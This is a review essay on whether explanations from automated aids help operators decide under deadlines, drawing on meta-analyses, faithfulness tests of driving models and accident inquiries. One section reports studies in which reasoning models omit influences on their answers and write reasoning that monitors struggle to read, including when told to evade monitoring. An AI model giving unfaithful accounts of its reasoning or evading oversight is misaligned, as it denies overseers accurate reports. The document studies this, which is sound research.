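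In three of the six monitoring-only studies, people watched the same robot squad member. The six experiments in Tatasciore and colleagues' analysis all come from one laboratory and use one task, so they can't show whether a ship's navigator would benefit as much.

### What they counted as transparency

In all 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, researchers built up the display from less information to more. This design shows whether the fuller display was better, but not always which part helped. For example, if a display adds predicted outcomes and uncertainty in one step, either could have caused the result.

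Sargent and colleagues seem to have defined transparency broadly. Short (2026) draws on their work in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis that Wickens co-supervised, to list several forms of transparency, including an explanation of how the system works, the system's confidence in its own prediction, and the raw data behind that prediction. An operator can use the raw data to check a prediction, and the confidence rating mainly to judge how carefully to check it.

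Of the 46 experiments eligible for Rajabiyazdi's review, 30 measured how well people did the task. The analysis of ten studies covers comparisons in which one display had exactly one more kind of information than the other. This makes the comparison fairer, but it still combines quite different changes, such as adding reasons to a display that shows only the system's status and adding uncertainty to one that already shows the status, reasons and predictions.

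*Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi) concludes that the ten studies it covers do not show that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies. Transparency could still help in some systems and harm in others, or have a modest benefit that ten studies are too few to establish.

Even a clear average benefit would not guarantee that transparency helps in a new system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten experiments show an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval for that average from 0.01 to 0.59, and that the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.4. The prediction interval, which is the range that should contain the effect in 95% of comparable new systems, would run from about −0.7 to 1.3, so a new display could still make operators perform worse.

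Rajabiyazdi divided the ten studies by the number of tasks that participants had to do at once and by the skill they needed, but the groups were too small to show in which systems transparency helps. The split by tasks produced groups of six, two and two studies, and the split by skill produced groups of eight, one and one.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people performed better with an AI that explained its decisions than with no AI, but it found no effect of the explanations when the comparison was with an AI that gave only its prediction. Short cites the meta-analysis as finding that explanations improve people's performance, but the improvement appeared only in the comparison with no AI. The comparison with unexplained advice is the relevant one for an operator who already has the system's advice.

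### Good advice, bad advice and failures

Short quotes Sargent and colleagues' effect sizes separately for routine tasks and for recovery when the automation fails.

| Effect of more transparency | Overall | Routine tasks | Automation failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Effect sizes like these usually give the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If these do, −0.99 means that a typical person with more transparency makes fewer errors than about 84% of people with less. For failures, the figure is about 67%. That is still an improvement, but the effect is less than half as large on the table's scale, and failures are when an operator most needs to notice a problem.

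The overall figure for errors (−0.99) is almost the same as the figure for routine tasks. If it is a weighted average of the figures for routine tasks and failures, failures had only about 5% of the weight. The overall figure would then be weak evidence that explanations protect against a machine's mistakes, because it would come almost entirely from cases where the machine was working.

The increase in dependence during failures is harder to interpret because a single average could reflect either of two behaviors. People may have followed the automation more when it was wrong, which would be worrying. Or they may have gone back to using it sooner after a failure because they understood what had happened, which could be reasonable.

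Tatasciore and colleagues' analysis is clearer because its six experiments measured accepted good advice and rejected bad advice separately. On average, high transparency raised the share of good advice people accepted, but not the share of bad advice they rejected. In the first of the two newest experiments, for example, people accepted 92% of the good advice with high transparency and 88% with low. High transparency also made people more inclined to agree with the advice in general.

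The researchers also report higher sensitivity (d′). A reader could easily take this to mean that people became better at catching errors, but d′ also rises when people accept more good advice and catch no more errors. Suppose that people reject 70% of the bad advice with either display, and that acceptance of good advice rises from 88% to 92%. Then d′ increases from 1.70 to 1.93. The usual measure of bias is

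c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where a negative value means a tendency to accept. In this example it moves from −0.33 to −0.44. People have become better at telling good advice from bad by this measure, and more inclined to agree, while letting through just as many of the machine's mistakes.

How much this matters depends on how often the advice is wrong, so a review that averages over systems of different reliability may hide real differences. Short describes four earlier experiments that varied both reliability and transparency. In two of them, neither changed the other's effect. In the other two, Gegoff and colleagues found that transparency weakened the effect of reliability on people's trust, while Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) found that transparency strengthened it.

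### Response times and deadlines

An average for accuracy is of limited use to someone with a deadline without one for time, because people may make fewer errors simply by taking longer. The figures Short quotes from Sargent and colleagues do not include response times. Rajabiyazdi's analysis covers "task performance", which can include both speed and accuracy. If a reviewer combines the two, a display that makes people more accurate but slower could appear to have no effect.

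Van de Merwe and colleagues considered response time separately. Among the experiments in which people answered a system's proposals, transparency slowed responses in one, sped them up in two and made no difference in another. The results were more favourable when people supervised the system. In Skraaning and Jamieson's first two experiments, for instance, crews responded faster to problems in the plant when the automation was more transparent.

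In the uninhabited-vehicle analysis, people made correct decisions faster and had a lower workload with high transparency. They may have saved some of that time by checking the advice less, as participants did when Loft and colleagues gave them a calculator to verify it. Less checking would also fit the finding that people got no better at rejecting bad advice. The times cover only correct decisions, so they exclude the time people spent on proposals they judged wrongly.

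The reviews allow only a partial count of how many experiments imposed a deadline:

- In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, six of the 17 experiments asked people only to monitor, so there was no proposal to answer in time. The reviewers do not record time limits for the other 11.
- Rajabiyazdi sorted experiments by the information added, the number of tasks and the skill required, but not by the time allowed.
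- In the uninhabited-vehicle analysis, at least three of the six experiments had a limit. Two allowed 24 and 30 seconds for each decision, and Tatasciore and Loft allowed either 12 or 25.

A deadline in an experiment also doesn't necessarily put people under pressure. If they usually answer in 11 seconds, a 30-second limit will seldom affect them. Tatasciore and Loft tested the same displays with different deadlines, but Tatasciore and colleagues left that experiment out of their average for decision time because the deadline had affected how long people took.

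None of these averages therefore shows how the benefit of transparency changes as the deadline gets shorter, or that transparency adds no workload when time is short. A manufacturer can't cite the 81 studies as evidence that its explanations work in 12 seconds. It can cite Tatasciore and Loft, whose participants still benefited from transparency at 12 seconds, but that is one experiment on one task.

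## Whether machines can produce true explanations in time

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the explanations themselves or built an aid simple enough for a display to show its whole calculation. A working drone or car has to produce its own explanations. These can be false about the world, as when a drone reports mist in clear air. They can also be unfaithful, meaning that they give a reason other than the one that produced the decision. Suppose there is mist, but the drone descended because its altitude sensor was failing. An operator who reads "Descending because of mist" and checks the video will see mist and accept the explanation.

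Software can produce a reason in at least four ways. For the mist drone, the results might look like this (the wording is invented):

| Method | Where the reason comes from | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The logged trigger and action | "Mist detected. Descending to 15 m to keep the ground in view." |
| Planner | The costs of the chosen and rejected options | "At 30 m, more likely to miss the person." |
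| Input attribution | The parts of the image that affected the detection | A video frame with the distant trees outlined |
| Language model | Text that the model generates | "Mist is hiding the ground, so I am flying lower to continue the search." |

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from tests of the software alone, with no operator involved.

### Filling a template

DroneResponse, the system behind the mist example, builds its explanations from templates. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes how a drone sends three snippets of text when it changes its behaviour: the event ("misty weather conditions"), the response ("reduced altitude by 8 m") and the rationale ("limited visibility"). Software on the ground then chooses one of four templates and inserts the snippets. The choice depends on whether the trigger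 came from inside or outside the drone, and on whether the machine or a person started the change.

They report no timings, but a computer can insert three phrases in well under a millisecond. Nearly all the delay would come from detecting the mist and sending the message.

The message should report the event that made the drone's software switch behaviour, so that the explanation is faithful to that step. A developer can test this in simulation by deleting the mist event. The drone should then stay at 30 metres and send no message. The test should also include two events at once, because a drone that detects mist just as its battery runs low might report one and act on the other. The rationale needs a separate check after each software update, since a developer wrote it in advance and the update may have made it wrong.

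Even a faithful template repeats the drone's mistakes. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, for example, a drone tracked an object it had mistaken for a person. Hastie, Lohan and colleagues wanted a robot to report what it is actually doing, "not what it thinks it's doing", in *The ORCA Hub* (2018), a research plan for offshore robots. For altitude, this means reporting a sensor reading instead of the number in the command to descend. The drone has no second instrument to check for mist, so its operator still needs the video frame.

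### Reading reasons off a planner

Some software chooses an action by giving each option a cost and picking the cheapest. The explanation can then come from the same numbers, as it did for the ship planner that Jose and colleagues tested. Here is an invented set for the drone:

| Cost | Descend to 15 m | Stay at 30 m | Fly home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the person | 10 | 45 | 60 |
| Hitting something | 15 | 5 | 2 |
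| Delay | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery use | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 53 | 63 |

Descending scores 11 points better than staying at 30 metres. It is 35 points better on the risk of missing the person and 24 points worse on the other three factors combined. The explanation can give the largest advantage as the reason, and it stays short because it only compares descending with staying at 30 metres.

The numbers also allow a direct test of faithfulness by changing the supposed cause and running the planner again. If the penalty for missing the person from 30 metres fell from 45 to anything below 34, the drone would stay where it was. In clear air that penalty might be 12, so mist is the reason for the descent. The margin could also help the operator, because a plan chosen by a margin of 1 point deserves more scrutiny than one chosen by a margin of 40.

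If the planner has stored the costs of its rejected options, the explanation takes only a few subtractions. But planners often save time by discarding options before scoring them fully. If the operator asks why the drone didn't fly around the mist and the planner never scored that route, the software has to plan it first, which could take as long as the original decision. Hastie and colleagues proposed using a robot's planning structures to explain its actions and why its plans fail, but their paper sets out aims and contains no timings or results.

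As with the ship planner, the explanation also can't reveal what the planner overlooked, such as a power line missing from the map.

### Finding which inputs mattered

A neural network that recognises mist has no such list of costs. It turns the pixels of an image into a score, and an attribution method estimates how much each part of the image contributed. A simple version covers one patch at a time:

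contribution of a patch = score for the whole image − score with the patch covered

Suppose the network gives mist a score of 0.92. Covering the distant trees lowers the score to 0.41, so the trees contributed 0.51. Covering the grass lowers it only to 0.90, so the grass contributed 0.02. The display would therefore outline the trees.

The delay depends on how many times the network has to run. At an assumed 20 milliseconds a run, testing 100 patches one after another takes 2 seconds. Gradient methods are much faster because they need only roughly one pass forwards through the network and one back. However, they calculate how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and that may differ from how it would respond to removing the mist. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reported that LIME, a popular method that runs the network on many altered copies of an image, took about 10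 minutes per image with a large network of the time. Modern hardware is far quicker, but a developer would still have to measure the delay on the drone's own computer.

To test faithfulness, a developer can cover the outlined patches and check whether the score falls more than it does after covering random patches of the same size. Another test replaces the network's learned settings with random ones. When Adebayo and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, some methods produced nearly the same pictures as before, so those pictures could not have shown what the network had learned.

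Covering a patch with grey may change the network's score simply because the network has never seen a grey square in the sky. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using software to paint objects out of driving footage and fill in a plausible background. Five people rated three such programs, and the best, which also erases shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61 out of 5. The researchers still had to correct outlines by hand and reject some frames, including some where a removed car's red glare remained. This method works in a laboratory but is too slow for an operator waiting for an answer.

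An outline around the trees also doesn't show the operator what the network found there, which could be mist, a smear on the lens or low sun. The outline explains only the detection, so she still needs a template or a planner to connect the mist with the descent.

### Having a language model write the reason

Several driving models from 2025 and 2026, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce both a written reason and a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. The written reason can cover every step from detecting a pedestrian to braking, which makes it attractive as an explanation.

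Machines can also produce explanations quickly. Nvidia's 2025 paper on its model Alpamayo-R1 reported a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 survey by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, describes wordy reasoning as too slow for real-time driving.

A 12-word reason takes about 3 seconds to read. In that time, a car making ten plans a second has made 30 new ones, so the text goes out of date before anyone can finish reading it. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed in *VLADriveBench* that the reasoning of Alpamayo models sometimes switched between conflicting decisions, such as turning left and turning right, from one step to the next. A display would have to keep one reason on the screen while the car might already be following another.

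The wording also doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful. Tang and colleagues explain that some models derive the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, but the trajectory doesn't depend on the text. The text may then give a plausible reason for a decision that the model reached in another way.

### Changing the reason to see whether the action changes

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is true by replacing the reason it wrote and having it calculate a trajectory from the new text, with everything else unchanged. If they change "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear" and the car still plans to stop, the original reason was probably not what made it stop.

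A model might also react to new wording that means the same thing. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of the edit = change after the edit − change after a paraphrase

They measured each change as the average distance, in metres, between corresponding points on the old and new trajectories. The table gives some of their results. For comparison, the last column shows how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the camera images.

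| Model | Reason deleted | Decision taken from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to wrong text. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it, so its planning justification can't have determined its path. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to content, but even the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasons and actions is weak. That conclusion depends partly on the comparison, since blanking every camera is a drastic change. The same rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory by about 2.1 metres, which could matter greatly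 near a pedestrian.

Nguyen and colleagues found a stronger effect in a driving simulator. They gave the Alpamayo 1.5 model false reasons to brake on an empty road. With a false report of a car ahead, it travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than with its own reasons. On another route, the model kept getting stuck because it hallucinated obstacles such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers inserted a reason to accelerate, it finished the route in all four trials.

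ORION reacted to text regardless of its meaning. A reason originally paired with braking shortened ORION's planned movement over 3 seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet ORION's stated intentions were compatible with its actions 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation, and it had the best overall agreement of the models tested. High agreement between words and actions is therefore not evidence that the words influenced the actions.

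In *CausalDriveBench*, by contrast, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that the reasons had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5. In a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light, they inserted five incompatible reasons, including that the light had turned red and that the car should turn left. The planned trajectories stayed close together whichever reason was inserted. Another model, OpenREAD, followed the inserted reasons only when the researchers hid the camera images.

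The choice of scene may explain part of the disagreement about Alpamayo. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator unlike the model's training data, which probably made the images less informative and let the text have more influence. They regard their effect sizes as an upper bound. Chembu and colleagues used real footage of an open junction, where the images alone may have determined how the model drove. But Alpamayo ignored the reasons in their test even when they hid the images, which the choice of scene doesn't explain. They also tested only one scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo on 349 real driving events and found a modest effect. Alpamayo's reasons probably influence its driving somewhat, and more in some scenes than in others. An operator can't tell from a stated reason how much it influenced the driving.

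Changing the images instead of the text gives a more encouraging result for the stated reasons. When Manalu and colleagues painted out the object that a model had named, its new reason no longer cited that object, so the text depended on the scene. But the new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

### Checking a reason against the plan

A separate program could compare the stated reason with the planned trajectory and warn the operator when the two don't match. To see how well this would work, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged a reason reliable if it described the scene accurately, proposed something safe and made sense. A third of the reasons failed, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. The trajectory did not follow 26 of the 100 reliable reasons. In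 the remaining 74 pairs, about half of the original 150, the reason was reliable and the trajectory followed it.

Reasons for keeping to a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes, a manoeuvre that a supervisor would have good cause to question, were reliable in only 16 of 42. The sample was deliberately varied, so ordinary driving could produce fewer failures. One person also labelled most of the pairs.

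Comparing an explanation with a trajectory is difficult when the road bends. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation described a nudge to the left to avoid a trash bin, but its trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent right. Within its lane, the car had moved left, as described. This casts doubt on another result from Manalu and colleagues, who reported that Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 cases, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on a different set of scenes. They judged direction from the sideways position of the trajectory's end, so some of Alpamayo's apparent contradictions may be due to bends in the road.

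Yu and colleagues' simplest checking program matched phrases to movements by fixed rules. The others used an AI model to judge whether the reason and trajectory agreed. All four AI models did better when given lane information as well as the trajectory, and the table shows their results with both.

| Checker | Disagreements found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
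| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |

Only the fixed rules and Jev could roughly keep up with a new plan every 0.1 seconds, and about half of Jev's alarms were false. An operator may not need every plan checked, though. If she has 10 seconds to approve a manoeuvre, she could usually wait 3.75 seconds for DeepSeek's more accurate warning. But one check in twenty took longer than 12.3 seconds, so she would sometimes have to decide without the warning.

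The warnings appear relevant to safety. Among the reliable reasons, 27% of the trajectories that disagreed with their reason were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that agreed. These percentages are based on only nine unsafe trajectories, and two of those agreed with their reasons, so even a perfect check for agreement would have missed them. Agreement also does not show that a reason is faithful, because a model like ORION could pass the check even if its words had no sensible influence on its driving.

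Developers can also train a model so that its stated reasons match its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that the model earns when its stated reason makes it more confident in its own trajectory than a reason for a different manoeuvre would. This should strengthen the link between reasons and actions, but both could still be wrong, since a model could learn to give reasons that match a bad manoeuvre.

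### Whether reasoning models state what influenced them

General-purpose reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and researchers have tested whether they mention what influenced them. The tester adds a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours answer C, and examines cases where the hint changes the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that two models, both now old, often left out such hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. More recent work by Duzan and Cooper Stickland, cited by Yu and colleagues, found that programs monitoring a model's reasoning were much worse at detecting an implicit influence on its behaviour than an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning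 was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the evidence of evasion came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

Reasoning that leaves out a hint can still be true in other respects. Manalu and colleagues cite recent work that warns against judging faithfulness by an omitted influence alone. But the omitted influence may be the one the operator needed to know about, as with the failing altitude sensor.

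### Unfaithful reasons and short deadlines

A fluent but unfaithful reason does the most harm when the operator can't check it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator who has time to check the video and instruments catches 80% of the system's bad proposals, whatever reason it gives. Without time to check, she accepts 70% of bad proposals when the system gives no reason and 90% when it gives a fluent false one. If she can check nine proposals in ten, the false reasons raise the share of bad proposals she accepts from 25% to 27%. If she can check only one in ten, they raise it from 65% to 83%.

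In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, written narratives made people follow an AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which gives some support to the assumption that fluent text increases acceptance. The calculation may understate the harm, since a convincing reason could also persuade an operator not to check even when she has time.

One reply is that people often act well on simple, incomplete reasons. A driver can steer around an obstacle without knowing what it is, and an operator who reads "Mist detected" but sees clear air can stop the descent without knowing how the neural network works. A passenger could usually have told from ORION's reasons whether the car was about to slow down, even though those reasons did not meaningfully influence its actions.

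This is a good defence of incomplete reasons, which give the operator less to check. It is a weaker defence of unfaithful reasons because they can lead her to check the wrong thing. In the failing-sensor example, she would spend her few seconds confirming that there was mist.

An experiment with trained operators could show how much faithfulness matters in practice. Researchers would first sort a real system's reasons into faithful and unfaithful ones by changing the stated cause and checking whether the action changed. Operators would then judge a mixture of good and bad proposals within 5, 15 or 60 seconds, with no reason, a short template, a faithful sentence or an unfaithful sentence of the same length. If they told good proposals from bad equally well with both kinds of sentence, even at 5 seconds, faithfulness would matter little for that job, and a designer could reasonably choose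 whichever reason was quickest to produce and read. If unfaithful sentences impaired operators' judgment more as the deadline shortened, the designer should prefer a faithful template or no reason. Some of the bad proposals would need a stated reason that is true but hides the real fault, such as mist that is really there when the sensor is also failing, because operators could not detect that fault by looking at the video.

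## Evidence from accidents, working operators and records of use

Researchers cannot run an experiment in which operators might really shoot down an airliner, so the best evidence about such decisions comes from official inquiries, which reconstruct what the operators knew and when. Interviews with people who work under time pressure, and records of how people use AI software, provide evidence about more routine work.

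### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship's crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute to make that decision. Investigators used the ship's recordings to compare what he heard with what the ship's sensors had detected.

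| What the captain heard | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was an F-14 | One brief reply in a military code, which the airliner had not sent |
| It had left the airliners' route | It was 3 or 4 miles from the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide |
| It was descending towards the ship | It had climbed steadily since take-off |
| It was not answering warnings | True |

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft but left people to identify them. An identification supervisor used IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a radio query that aircraft transponders answer automatically. He received one reply in a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment was still querying the area around the airport, where he had first pointed it, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14, and the label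 stayed although the reply never came again. A label reading "F-14: one military reply, not repeated" would have taken about two seconds to read.

Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the findings as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that correcting this error would have changed much. The crew would still have faced an unidentified aircraft approaching from a partly military airfield and not answering.

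The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, although small readouts on the consoles did. In the last half-minute before the captain's decision, a crew member mistakenly began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined the captain's decision, because a hostile aircraft could still have attacked from the airliner's true altitude of about 13,000 feet.

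The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* traces the false report to a reassigned track number. The captain asked about the aircraft using a number that the computer had since given to a US Navy jet. The reply, that it was descending at 450 knots, was correct for the jet. Crist, by contrast, had attributed the error to stress, which can lead people to perceive what they already expect.

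The two accounts call for different remedies. If a crew member misperceives the altitude, an arrow beside the track number could show everyone that the aircraft is climbing. Crowe recommended something similar for the large screens. But if the captain asks about the wrong track number, even an accurate arrow will mislead him. He needs to select the aircraft on the map, so that the answer can only be about that aircraft.

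The captain of a nearby ship, the USS *Sides*, had watched the aircraft climb and judged it to be an airliner. He did not share this view because he assumed that the crew of the *Vincennes* had better information than he did. More explanation from Aegis would not have given them his assessment, which would have been useful.

### Displaying the evidence for and against a threat

The Navy responded with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In its early tests, experienced officers made errors similar to those on the *Vincennes*. They mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first judgement of a threat despite new information. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display designed to reduce these errors.

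One panel plotted the selected aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so that nobody had to remember whether it was climbing. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with anything unknown and anything the officer would have to assume. For the Iranian airliner, it might have looked like this (the wording is invented):

| For "threat" | Against "threat" | Assumed |
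|---|---|---|
| Heading for the ship; no answer to warnings; one F-14 code | Climbing; inside air corridor; no fighter radar detected | It carries a weapon that can reach the ship |

This explanation is fuller than most of those in the laboratory experiments because it includes reasons to reject the assessment. Reading it all would take about 10 seconds. The captain of the *Vincennes* could have spared that time during his four minutes, though perhaps not in the last minute.

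Eight teams of expert officers each completed two simulated peacekeeping missions with the prototype and two without it. With the prototype, they identified more of the important contacts early and midway through a mission, though not near the end. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats and spent less time asking one another for basic data.

The experiment compared the whole prototype with the existing displays, so it can't show what the list of evidence contributed. Officers said the list helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it, and rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral craft. But observers who noted each minute what the officers were looking at found that they looked mostly at the aircraft's data, its altitude history and the planned responses. One would expect this of people who decide by recognising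 a familiar situation.

Morrison and colleagues also dropped a panel of coloured squares that showed how closely an aircraft matched a known threat, because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

The results do not include how often teams attacked neutral aircraft, the error that prompted the programme. Timely defence is an improvement only when the threat is real, and the crew of the *Vincennes* believed they were defending their ship in time when they shot down an airliner.

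### The Patriot losses

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system itself had classified the aircraft as threats, which Aegis had not done in 1988, so the Patriot operators were judging a machine's classification.

The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) records that they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile based on its flight path and its failure to answer identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, among other signs. The Tornado was actually descending towards its base with a faulty transponder.

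The crew could have read those reasons in a minute, but doing so would probably have made them more confident. "Descending towards you, no friendly reply" was true and accurately explained the classification, but the crew also needed to know that a friendly aircraft coming in to land could match it. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

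The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All coalition aircraft used both an encrypted and an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes. A message such as "No reply on one of two channels, other channel not loaded" would have given the crew a reason for doubt. The crew also lacked the communications equipment that would have shown them more of the surrounding air traffic.

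According to the Ministry's summary, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The system might therefore have helped them more by showing that the classification was provisional, and how much of their minute they could safely wait before firing, than by explaining the classification.

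Earlier tests had shown that the Patriot system misclassified aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory review, reports that operator training never included this information. He also criticises training built on routine drills, which left crews poorly prepared to question the system. These failures began years before the crew's one minute, so a better display would have been a late remedy.

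An operator also needs to know how common real threats are. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If, hypothetically, the system mistook one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. Operators could learn this in a briefing before their shift, but not from an explanation of a single classification.

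US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The Defense Science Board placed more of the responsibility on the system's design. It judged the displays, software and largely automatic operation poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. More control would help only if operators had some independent information with which to question the system.

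### Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was far too high relative to the airflow. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the nose down in that situation, and it responded to that sensor alone. The captain raised the nose more than 20 times with a switch on his control column, and each time MCAS pushed it down again.

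The pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Indonesia's transport safety committee, in its 2019 final report, listed the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training among nine contributing factors. The captain's control column shook as if the aircraft were about to stall, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, but none of these warnings explained why the nose kept going down. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed would have pointed towards the cause, but it did not work on this aircraft.

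The US National Transportation Safety Board observed in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS without simulating the alerts that would accompany a failed sensor. The Lion Air pilots had to deal with several problems at once rather than the single one in the tests, so a time limit based on those tests would have been too short for them.

When a system can detect that its reason for acting is doubtful, not acting is sometimes better than explaining the action. When Boeing's MCAS pushed the nose down, the message "Nose down: left sensor high, right sensor normal" would have told the pilots what was happening and why it was wrong. They would also have needed to know that two switches on the centre console could stop it. But software that could produce this message would have to compare the sensors, and it could then leave the nose alone when they disagreed. Boeing later redesigned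 MCAS so that it no longer activates if the two sensors disagree.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The airborne collision-avoidance system TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend without explaining why it chose that direction, though a screen shows the other aircraft's position. It first announces nearby traffic, then gives the command if a collision still seems likely. The command typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and the system's designers assumed that pilots would begin to respond within 5 seconds.

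Part of the reason is that the units on the two aircraft coordinate. If one tells its crew to climb, the other tells its crew to descend. Pilots can learn this in training, and then "Climb, climb" is enough, provided everyone has learned the same thing.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The German accident investigation bureau's 2004 report gives this sequence:

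| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's operating manual described TCAS as an additional aid and ranked the controller's instructions above it. Other rules and manuals of the time gave TCAS priority or were unclear. The controller, who was working alone at two screens, did not know that TCAS had issued commands.

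The explanation "Climb, other aircraft is descending" would have taken about two seconds to hear and would have exposed the conflict. It might have persuaded the Tupolev's crew, but by then they were already descending on a controller's orders, and they would have had to decide which source to believe. A fixed rule removes that decision, and after the accident the International Civil Aviation Organization made it clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise.

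A later version of TCAS also replaced the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster when they should have slowed their climb or descent. Pilots needed a command they didn't have to interpret, and adding a reason would have given them more words to hear.

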